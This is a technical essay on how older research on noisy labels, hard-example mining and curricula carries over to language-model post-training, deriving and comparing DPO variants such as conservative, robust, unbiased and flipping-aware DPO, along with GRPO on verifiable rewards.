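# Older Robust-Learning Ideas in Language Model Alignment: Noisy Labels, Hard Examples and Curricula

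## Post-training and the older research on unreliable training data

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, give answers people want and solve problems correctly. The open post-training recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) uses three kinds of data: prompts with example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and tasks whose answers a program can check.

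Little of this data is clean. People disagree about which of two answers is better, programs that check answers make mistakes, and some problems are far too easy or far too hard for the model training on them. Machine-learning researchers faced the same difficulties much earlier, mostly with image classifiers and simple linear models, and developed many methods and theorems. How much of that work carries over depends on how closely the newer training problems match the older ones mathematically, and for preference data the match is close.

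### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is better. To turn such comparisons into scores, developers mostly use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between the scores:

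P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses. Developers fit it to preference pairs so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

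Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward function, the penalized problem has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for a response equals the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for r gives the reward as β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a margin that anyone can compute from the language model itself:

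z = β log[π(better) / π_ref(better)] − β log[π(worse) / π_ref(worse)]

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model, and the label determines which response is called "better" and which "worse". DPO minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−z)) over the pairs.

That is the loss of logistic regression, one of the oldest classifiers in statistics. The input is a prompt with two responses, the sign of z is the model's guess about which is better, and the size of z is its confidence. Reversing a label turns z into −z and changes nothing else, so a wrong preference label is mathematically the same as a wrong label in two-class classification. Generalized preference optimization, a later framework, treats the logistic loss as one choice among many functions of z. But as Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO*, the older theorems bound a classifier's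 error on clean data, while alignment is concerned with the quality of the model that writes the text. Guarantees about that quality need further proof.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair affects the model's update. Each pair's weight is proportional to σ(−z), which is about 0.05 at z = 3, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.95 at z = −3. A pair that the model ranks against its label at z = −3 therefore gets about 20 times the weight of one it ranks correctly at z = 3. Rafailov and colleagues found some such weighting necessary because the model could degenerate without it. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *ROPO* that the weighting is risky when the label itself is wrong.

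### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

For mathematics and code, a program can often judge answers in place of an annotator. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* introduced, uses such automatic checks to set the model's reward, commonly 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

The best-known algorithm for this setting, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a trained reward model rather than a checker supplied the scores. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer i receives an advantage:

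Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt contributes nothing.

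*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows how the strength of the update varies between those extremes. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times a direction that points from the wrong answers towards the right ones. For groups of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 with four correct answers, 0.43 with two, 0.33 with one and zero with none, so how much a model can learn from a prompt depends on its difficulty, even when every reward is correct. On Big-Math, a set of some 215,000 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong and so produce no update. The variant DAPO discards these groups, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses the same filter. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation,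 which changes how much weight easy and hard problems get.

### Three older lines of research

Research on noisy labels deals with classifiers whose training labels are partly wrong. Researchers took up the problem because labels from crowd workers and web searches are cheap but error-prone, and a large neural network can memorize the mistakes. Natarajan and colleagues published a widely used method for the two-class case in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks with many classes in 2017. Later remedies include changes to the network, stronger regularization (penalties that discourage memorizing), loss functions that tolerate errors, and filters that remove suspect examples.

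Hard-example mining began as a response to a different problem, an excess of easy examples. A face detector scans thousands of windows in each image, and nearly all of them show plain background. In the 1990s, researchers addressed this by training a detector, running it on images without faces, collecting the windows it wrongly accepted, and training again with those included. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) credits Sung and Poggio with the idea, which was first called bootstrapping and later hard negative mining. According to the short history in *Representation Learning from Limited Educational Data with Crowdsourced Labels* (2020), Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that the procedure reaches the best possible solution for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016)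 moved the selection inside the training loop of a deep network, choosing examples by their current loss.

Curriculum research concerns the order in which a model sees its training examples. Training a neural network can settle on a poor solution. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a network which sees easy examples first and harder ones later, much as pupils do, might learn faster and reach a better solution. In 2010, Kumar and colleagues introduced self-paced learning, which treats an example as easy if the model's current loss on it is low.

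These lines of research imply conflicting treatments of the same example. When the model's loss on an example is high, a researcher worried about noisy labels suspects a mistake and drops the example, one who mines hard examples trains on it more, and one who builds curricula saves it for later. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, describe the same problem for preference pairs, where a low margin may indicate an informative hard case or a bad label, and the usual losses treat the two alike.

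### Three models of label noise

Whether a remedy works depends on how the label errors are distributed across the data. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the relevant types of distribution.

**Uniform noise** means that every example has the same probability of being mislabeled, as when an annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button. For preference pairs, this probability is the flip rate, ε.

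**Class-conditional noise** depends only on an example's true label. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of annotators mistaking trucks for cars in low-resolution images. In a preference task, the two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", so an annotator who tends to favor the first response makes this type of error.

**Instance-dependent noise** varies with the example. Annotators confuse two similar responses more often than two very different ones. They may also favour longer answers, or fluent but wrong ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both biases among common sources of preference error.

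Liang and colleagues argue that the first two models are equivalent for preference pairs, because swapping the two responses changes the class. The argument holds if the order of presentation is random. Suppose an annotator errs on 10% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 30% when it comes second. If the order is random and not recorded, every pair has a flip rate of 20%. The argument fails if, for instance, the stronger model's answer always appears on the left. The issue may be minor with human annotators, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no significant preference for either position.

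The 2020 survey notes that most algorithms assumed label noise was independent of the example, because noise that varies with the example, called instance-dependent noise, is complicated to model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that noise in preference data is typically instance-dependent.

Papers also differ in what they count as "noise". Under Bradley and Terry's model, people sometimes choose the lower-scoring response without making any error. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues count only flips on top of that randomness, while Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count every label that disagrees with the higher score. Labels drawn directly from Bradley and Terry's formula therefore have a flip rate of zero under the first definition,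 but under the second, in Gao and colleagues' calibration, they are between 20% and 25% noisy on a summarization dataset and just under 30% noisy on a dialogue dataset.

### How noisy preference data is

The most frequently repeated figure is 20% to 40%. Liang and colleagues cite seven studies for it, including one by Gao and colleagues that gives ranges of 19–37% for crowd workers, 15–41% for AI annotators and 21–37% for reward models. Gao and colleagues compiled most of these numbers from earlier papers, so the 20% to 40% range rests on fewer measurements than one might expect from the number of papers quoting it.

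Most such numbers measure disagreement between annotators, since nobody has the true labels. *TaP* (2025) reports that three doctoral students labelled 300 pairs and agreed on nearly 80%, and compares this with a range of 60–75%. If two annotators err independently at rate ε, they agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), so 75% agreement implies an error rate of about 15%, not 25%, and 60% implies about 28%. But if annotators share a bias, such as favouring longer answers, they can agree on wrong labels, and the true error rate is then higher than this formula implies. This is a reason for caution about the agreement of over 90% among AI annotators in the same study.

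People do not always agree with their own earlier judgments either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the researchers considered the weaker preferences so unreliable that they tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better".

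Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that don't match a trained classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. I would not read these as error rates, because the tool also flags correct labels that are hard to predict. Still, the wide spread is evidence against a single noise rate for all preference data.

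Some disagreement in preference data is not error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes real differences in values from answers people give when they have no preference. "Correcting" a difference in values removes a minority's view, and when people have no preference, there is no true label to recover.

### What happens when the noise rises

An early controlled study by Gao and colleagues measured the damage from wrong preference labels. They used the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model to define the true preferences and generated pairs of responses with a 770-million-parameter language model. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels through random flips, random choices weighted by the score gap, or Gaussian error added to the scores. After training with DPO, they counted how often the resulting model beat the model from before DPO.

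Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Liang and colleagues later quoted the 30-point loss without mentioning that it applied only above 40% noise, which makes DPO look more fragile at ordinary noise levels than the experiment found. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The three types of noise did similar damage at equal rates, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters but the type does not.

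The type of noise did affect which remedies worked. Stronger regularization failed against every type. Keeping only pairs with a wide score gap helped against the two types of noise concentrated on pairs with similar scores, even at a threshold that discarded over half the data. It didn't help against random flips, which affect pairs regardless of their score gap. The filter also used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, which developers don't have in practice.

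Newer experiments use larger models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped some preference labels in human-labelled data and had GPT-5 compare the resulting models with the model before DPO. Cho and colleagues compared random flips with flips chosen by response length, which teach the model to prefer shorter responses. They measured how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly.

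| Plain DPO, by share of labels flipped (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue, win rate | 85.4 | – | 80.4 | – | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries, win rate | 72.2 | – | 64.6 | – | 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue, win rate | 75.4 | – | 68.2 | – | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries, win rate | 73.9 | – | 65.4 | – | 54.5 |
| Cho and colleagues: Pythia-2.8B, dialogue, random flips, accuracy | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
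| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue, length-dependent flips, accuracy | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

The win rates broadly fit the earlier findings. In every row, they drop more when the share of flipped labels rises from 20% to 40% than when it rises from 0% to 20%, and DPO still helps at 40%. Since these datasets already contained errors, the true error rates are higher than the column headings. For example, if a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 40% at random brings the total to 45%.

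The last row fits less well with Gao and colleagues' conclusion. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by one point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by almost twelve. These results come from one small model and do not fall steadily, so the exact sizes are unreliable. But a plausible reason for the gap is that none of the three noise types in the 2024 experiment favoured a particular feature of the text, so the errors partly cancelled, whereas length-dependent errors all push the model in the same wrong direction. The finding that the type of noise does not matter probably holds only for errors without a common direction.

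### How an old idea reappears

Methods for coping with such errors have reached language models by at least three routes, and the evidence for each differs.

*Inheritance* means that the earlier researchers brought the idea to post-training themselves. A shared author and a citation to the older paper are good evidence of this. *Provably Robust DPO* qualifies because it cites the 2013 paper on two-class noise for its noise model, and one of its three authors, Nagarajan Natarajan, was the first author of that earlier paper.

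*Cited import* means that other people borrowed the idea and acknowledged it. The citation has to appear where the paper describes the mechanism, because a passing mention in a survey of related work proves little. For example, Liang and colleagues cite earlier work on noisy image labels at the step where they drop the pairs with the highest loss.

*Independent rediscovery* means that researchers found the idea again without drawing on the earlier work. Showing this requires a mathematical match between the methods and no reference to the older papers. Ideally, there is also some account of where the idea came from. A missing reference alone is weak evidence because people forget sources. Citation studies can measure how often a field cites its past, but not what a given author had read.

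Wang and colleagues write that they propose their framework "independently", and their reference list contains neither Natarajan's 2013 paper nor Patrini's 2017 paper. Yet their loss, −log[(e^z + a) / (e^z + 1)] with a = ε / (1 − ε), equals −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)] up to a constant. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down that second expression in 2024 before setting it aside for another loss. Wang and colleagues may well have derived their loss afresh, but they cite the 2024 paper, which cites the older literature, and use its method as a baseline.

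## Correcting the loss for a known rate of wrong labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues set aside one loss and chose another, and both have counterparts in older research on noisy labels. Both losses assume a known flip rate ε, and with either one, training on enough noisy labels leads to the same model as training on clean labels. But the two behave very differently on a single pair, and one had already proved easier to train with in experiments on image classifiers.

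### Backward and forward correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed in 2013 how to build a corrected loss from an ordinary one. For preference pairs the construction is short. Let ℓ(z) be the ordinary loss at margin z and L(z) the corrected loss. A pair whose true label gives margin z appears in the data with margin z with probability 1 − ε, and with margin −z with probability ε. The average corrected loss should equal the clean loss whichever response is truly better:

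(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z) = ℓ(z)

(1 − ε)L(−z) + εL(z) = ℓ(−z)

Solving these two equations gives

L(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss subtracts part of the loss that the pair would have with the opposite label. It is unbiased because its average over the random flips equals the clean loss for every model. The original version allows a different error rate for each class, but preference pairs need only one rate, ε, if the order of the responses is random. Natarajan and colleagues proved a bound on the error on clean data, in which the term for limited data grows with 1/(1 − 2ε). Their result assumes a bounded loss, and the logistic loss is bounded only if the margins are limited. In practice, they tuned the error rates on held-out data, and their methods exceeded 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted.

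The same paper contains a second method, which keeps the loss function unchanged but weights the two classes differently. When both classes have the same error rate, the correct weights are equal, so the method reduces to ordinary training. If annotators truly prefer a response with probability p, random flips change the recorded probability to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is above one half exactly when p is. Uniform flips therefore make preferences look weaker without changing which response looks better, so a flexible model with enough data should rank most pairs correctly without any correction.

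Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended the unbiased loss to many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They put the error rates in a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. Their "backward" correction multiplies the vector of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T. With two classes and equal error rates, this gives the formula above.

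Their "forward" correction changes the prediction instead. The network predicts the clean label, T converts this into a prediction of the noisy label, and the ordinary loss compares the result with the label in the dataset. For preference pairs, that gives

−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

This is the expression that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues set aside. Its guarantee is weaker on paper, because it has the same best solution as the clean loss but does not match the clean loss elsewhere. Even so, it usually did better when Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections with the true matrix:

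| Test accuracy (%) | No correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, 14 layers, 20% uniform noise | 83.7 | 81.5 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10 images, 32 layers, 20% uniform noise | 86.6 | 83.0 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 images, 44 layers, 20% uniform noise | 57.9 | 55.1 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-100 images, 44 layers, 60% class-dependent noise | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 |
| Film reviews, two classes, 40% noise in one and 5% in the other | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

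On all three image networks with uniform noise, backward correction did worse than no correction, even though it used the right error rates. Each image result comes from a single run, but the direction is consistent. Since both methods have guarantees for unlimited data, Patrini and colleagues suspected a problem with optimization. Inverting T can produce coefficients of very different sizes, and the resulting loss may be hard for a deep network to minimize. The two-class film reviews show no such gap, so the results for preference pairs were hard to predict from these experiments.

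Both corrections also need the error rates. Patrini and colleagues estimated them by training a network on the noisy labels and finding the examples it classified most confidently. If those examples truly belong to the predicted class, any probability the network gives to other classes reflects label noise. The same method would work for preferences if some pairs had an obvious winner, because a model fitted to noisy labels should give that winner a probability of about 1 − ε. But the estimate can fail badly. In the 60% noise test on CIFAR-100, forward correction reached 68.4% accuracy with the true rates but only 15.9% with estimated rates, slightly below no correction.

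### Conservative and robust DPO

The first widely used adjustment for noisy preferences was neither of these corrections. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues credit conservative DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. It applies label smoothing, an older technique that replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one. Instead of treating the recorded winner as better with probability 1, conservative DPO uses probability 1 − ε:

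(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z)

Robust DPO, the method that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose, is the unbiased loss from 2013 applied to DPO. The two formulas look alike apart from a minus sign and a denominator. A property of the logistic loss makes the difference much clearer. Since ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)),

ℓ(−z) = log(1 + e^z) = log[e^z(1 + e^(−z))] = ℓ(z) + z

Substituting this into both formulas gives

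conservative DPO: ℓ(z) + εz

robust DPO: ℓ(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO and robust DPO each add a term to the ordinary DPO loss that is linear in the margin. This term penalizes large margins in conservative DPO and rewards them in robust DPO. Adding a linear term does not change the curvature of a loss, which is why Natarajan and colleagues could prove that the corrected logistic loss stays convex.

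The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the margin of one pair when ε is 0.2. A negative value means training pushes the margin down.

| Gradient weight | z = −3 | z = 0 | z = 1.39 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Forward correction | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

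Conservative DPO reaches its minimum at z = ln 4, or about 1.39, where the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%. Robust DPO has no minimum on a single pair. Its weight never falls below 0.33, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss, without limit.

Suppose that, across many similar pairs, one type of response is always truly better, but 20% of the labels are flipped at random. Ordinary DPO learns to give the better response an 80% probability of being preferred, matching the labels. Conservative DPO smooths these noisy labels by another 20% and learns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Robust DPO moves towards the correct value, 100%. Conservative DPO therefore adds to the bias from the flips, although all three methods still favor the right response.

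The advantage of smoothing is steadier training. When a label flips, the gradient with respect to z changes by 1 under ordinary DPO, by 1 − 2ε under conservative DPO and by 1/(1 − 2ε) under robust DPO. At a flip rate of 40%, these changes are 1, 0.2 and 5. Robust DPO removes the bias but makes updates much noisier, while conservative DPO makes updates less noisy but leaves them biased.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, used this kind of trade-off to argue for smoothing. They treated the randomness in people's choices as part of their true preferences, assumed no labels were flipped afterwards, and calculated how much smoothing brings the gradient from one label closest to the average gradient. If people choose a response with probability q, the amount that minimizes squared error is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.42 for q = 0.7 and about 0.1 for q = 0.95. A related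 rule lowered the average test error in simulated logistic regressions with few examples relative to the number of parameters. The simulations set the smoothing from the true probabilities. Developers don't have these, so the method for language models estimates them from how often the model's predictions disagree with the labels.

### Positive and negative label smoothing

Researchers working on image classifiers had described the opposition between these two methods before DPO existed. In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied a smoothing rate r that can be positive or negative. With two classes, the opposite label receives a weight of r/2 and the recorded label 1 − r/2. If r is −0.67, for instance, the weights are −0.33 and 1.33, so training penalizes agreement with the opposite label.

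Conservative DPO corresponds to r = 2ε, and robust DPO to r = −2ε/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 20%, these are 0.4 and −0.67. Wei and colleagues derived the best rate for uniform noise as

r_opt = (r* − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)

where r* is the rate that would work best on clean labels. If clean data needs no smoothing, r* is zero and the formula gives robust DPO exactly. If clean data would benefit from a rate of 0.4, the best rate is 0.25 with 10% noise, zero with 20% and −0.5 with 30%. The flips gradually supply the smoothing that the model needed, and then too much of it. Conservative DPO instead increases smoothing as noise rises, so its usual rule runs in the wrong direction even where some smoothing helps.

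The experiments support the formula's direction, a lower smoothing rate for noisier labels, better than its exact values. On Splice, a small two-class dataset, a rate of 0.8 gave the best accuracy with clean labels, 98.0%. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 76.0% at that rate, 80.6% without smoothing and 84.5% at a rate of −8. But if r*, the best rate for clean labels, is 0.8, the formula predicts a best rate of zero at 40% noise. Even r* = 0 gives only −4. Accuracy with clean labels barely changed between rates of 0 and 0.8, so r* was hard to determine.

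On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, strong positive and strong negative smoothing both reached about 89% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary training. Negative smoothing was clearly better only at higher noise. It also tended to lead deep networks to poor solutions, so Wei and colleagues also tried starting from a partly trained network and reported whichever result was better.

They also proved that, with uniform noise, backward and forward correction are both forms of negative smoothing. This holds on every example for backward correction, but only at the best solution for forward correction, because its loss on a single pair is not the ordinary DPO loss plus a linear term. At z = −3 in the table above, forward correction has about a tenth of the weight of robust DPO, so two methods with the same ideal solution can behave very differently during training.

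### The guarantee for robust DPO and its first tests

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that robust DPO's error in estimating the model's parameters is at most proportional to

[1 / (1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. This is the same noise factor as in the 2013 bound. To reach a given error, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels: 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

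The theorem assumes, among other things, that the starting model produces sufficiently varied responses and that the scores determining the margins stay within fixed limits. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the largest allowed score. For neural networks, unlike models that are linear in their parameters, part of the bound does not shrink with more data. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a large network whose margins keep growing, and robust DPO's loss encourages that growth.

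The first test used film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, continued the opening of each review, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of continuations with a clear difference in score, flipped 40% of the labels at random and trained on the result. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

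This is a strong result at a very high noise level, but the task suits the method. Positive sentiment alone decides every pair, so correct labels on thousands of similar pairs can outweigh the wrong ones. By the formula for sample size, 10,000 pairs with 40% noise are equivalent to about 400 clean pairs, which may be plenty for learning to write positive reviews.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the corrections in training a reward model, which they then used for reinforcement learning. The rewards were 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing therefore helped in this pipeline, although it had hurt in the other.

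They also trained on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flips. The true noise rate was unknown, so they tried assumed rates from 10% to 40%. The 10% rate worked best, well below the 20% to 40% that papers usually quote. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

### Later comparisons

Newer comparisons have more mixed results. Wang and colleagues included corrected losses in their random-flip experiments and tuned the settings of every method. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) made the chance of a flip depend on the pair, which is called instance-dependent noise. The first four rows below are averages of the random-flip results over both datasets and all three flip rates. The last two rows come from the experiments with instance-dependent noise. All values are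 win rates against the model before preference training.

| Win rate (%) | No correction | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, random flips | 71.4 | 70.7 | 84.7 |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, random flips | 65.9 | 63.6 | 74.5 |
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B, random flips | 75.5 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B, random flips | 63.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| DPO, Llama-3.1-8B, 40% instance-dependent flips | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 |
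| DPO, Mistral-7B, 40% instance-dependent flips | 35.4 | 34.6 | 36.7 |

Robust DPO clearly outperformed ordinary DPO when labels were flipped at random. The same correction helped reward models only a little, and it had almost no effect when whether a label was flipped depended on the pair. The last result is the least surprising, because the unbiased loss assumes a single flip rate for all pairs.

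The first two rows may differ from the next two because the experiments used the margins differently. Wang and colleagues tested a reward model by having it pick the best of 20 responses, which depends only on how it ranks them. Uniform flips leave that ranking mostly unchanged, so the correction has little to fix. Flips also shrink the margins, which matters for DPO because a model trained with it moves further from its starting point as its margins grow.

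Part of robust DPO's advantage probably has nothing to do with noise. On summaries with no added flips, it won 85.9% of comparisons with Llama-3.2-3B, against 72.2% for DPO. IPO, which uses a squared loss instead of the logistic loss and doesn't correct for flips, won 86.5%. The original labels contain errors, but such a large gain without added noise suggests that ordinary DPO was poorly suited to the task. Robust DPO's extra push on every margin may have helped for that reason alone.

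### Why an unbiased loss can disappoint

An unbiased loss is correct on average over many flips of the same label. Preference datasets rarely provide those repetitions. Huang and colleagues note that each prompt appears only once or a few times.

In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu (2021) analyzed loss correction for networks large enough to memorize their training data. For examples that appear often, loss correction very probably does better than memorizing the noisy labels, but for rare examples it has a substantial chance of doing worse.

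For example, suppose an example appears three times, the flip rate is 20%, and two of the three labels are wrong. A network that memorizes the labels gives the right answer a probability of 33%. Correcting for 20% noise lowers this to (0.33 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 22%, because the correction treats the minority label as the likely error. At this flip rate, about one in ten examples with three labels has a wrong majority. If an example appears only once, its label is the only evidence, and robust DPO pushes the model as hard towards a wrong label as towards a right one.

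Language models generalize across prompts, so two different pairs can act as repetitions of each other. The IMDb task is an extreme case. General dialogue data should benefit less from this, because the reasons for preferring a response vary from prompt to prompt.

The lack of a lower limit on the loss makes errors in the assumed flip rate more dangerous. If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes ε′, the average robust loss on pairs with a certain winner is

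ℓ(z) + [ε − (1 − 2ε)ε′ / (1 − 2ε′)] z

The bracket is zero when the assumed rate ε′ is right. If ε′ is too low, the bracket is positive and the model becomes too cautious, as it does under ordinary DPO. If ε′ is too high, the bracket is negative and the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With 10% true noise and an assumed rate of 20%, the bracket is −0.17.

Wei and colleagues observed this effect on Waveform, another small dataset, where the loss on clean data was about 0.18. A smoothing rate of −0.67, which is right for 20% noise, gave a loss of 0.22 at 20% noise, −28 at 10% noise and −333 on clean labels. A rate of −1.5, which is right for 30% noise, gave about −62,000 at 10% noise.

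In DPO, margins this large mean that the model has moved far from the reference model, which the method is supposed to prevent. This is a problem even if the margins have the right sign and the classifier makes no more mistakes. A developer unsure of the flip rate should therefore use a low estimate of it in robust DPO.

### Unbiased DPO

Forward correction avoids the runaway loss because its value on one pair always stays between −log(1 − ε) and −log ε, however strongly the model agrees or disagrees with the label. Wang and colleagues' unbiased DPO equals forward correction up to a constant, so it is bounded in the same way. Its gradient with respect to the margin z shrinks toward zero when the margin is either very negative or very positive. With a flip rate of 20%, the gradient is largest at z = −0.69, where the model slightly disagrees with the label, and its size there is only 0.33.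 This is smaller than in ordinary DPO, so Wang and colleagues also tested a version rescaled to a maximum of 1.

The results fit the older finding that forward correction works better in deep networks. Averaged over the random-flip experiments, unbiased DPO won 85.9% of comparisons using Llama-3.2-3B and 79.4% using Qwen-3-1.7B, compared with 84.7% and 74.5% for robust DPO. The reward-model version also beat its robust counterpart, 79.4% to 75.7% with Llama and 70.1% to 65.9% with Qwen. On UltraFeedback, a more varied dataset, unbiased DPO beat robust DPO by about two points with both 8-billion-parameter models tested.

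Wang and colleagues also argue that overestimating the flip rate is safe with their loss. Their proof assumes that one response in each pair is certainly better, so an overestimate still leads the model towards the correct answer of 100%. Under Bradley and Terry's model, however, people may be divided. Suppose 70% prefer one response and random flips affect 10% of labels. The recorded preference is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 66%. A developer who assumes 30% noise will train the model towards (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 90%. The model still prefers the right response, but it exaggerates a moderate preference into a strong one. Overestimating is still safer here than with robust DPO because the push fades as the margin grows.

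Their extension to instance-dependent noise rests on the same argument. If every pair's flip rate is below one half, a developer can choose a single value above all of them. This approach again requires each pair to have a winner that is certain, and it cannot work if some kinds of pairs are mislabelled more than half the time.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues address that harder case with flipping-aware DPO, which uses the forward-corrected loss but replaces the single ε with a separate rate for each pair. A small logistic regression predicts this rate from the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and the margins that the model currently assigns. Training alternates between updating the regression and the language model.

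When a pair's estimated rate of wrong labels is zero, the loss is ordinary DPO. At one half, the label carries no information and the pair has no effect on training. Above one half, training reverses direction, so the language model learns to prefer the response the annotator rejected.

For their main tests, Xu and colleagues built a similar flip model with random settings. They adjusted it so that a chosen share of the pairs had a flip probability of at least 0.8, then reversed those pairs. A single assumed flip rate below one half cannot describe such pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, flipping-aware DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 55.9% for robust DPO. With Mistral-7B, the win rates were 59.0% and 36.7%, respectively.

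The test favors the method because the artificial errors came from the same kind of logistic model that flipping-aware DPO fits, while human errors may not follow such a simple rule. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by giving the fitted model only the length features, but its predicted flip probabilities still correlated at 0.94 with the true ones.

The method also depends on a good start. The theorem that the flip model converges quickly assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences, which is the goal of training. In practice, Xu and colleagues first train the flip model using what the language model has learned early on. On one dialogue dataset with 20% flips, this warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

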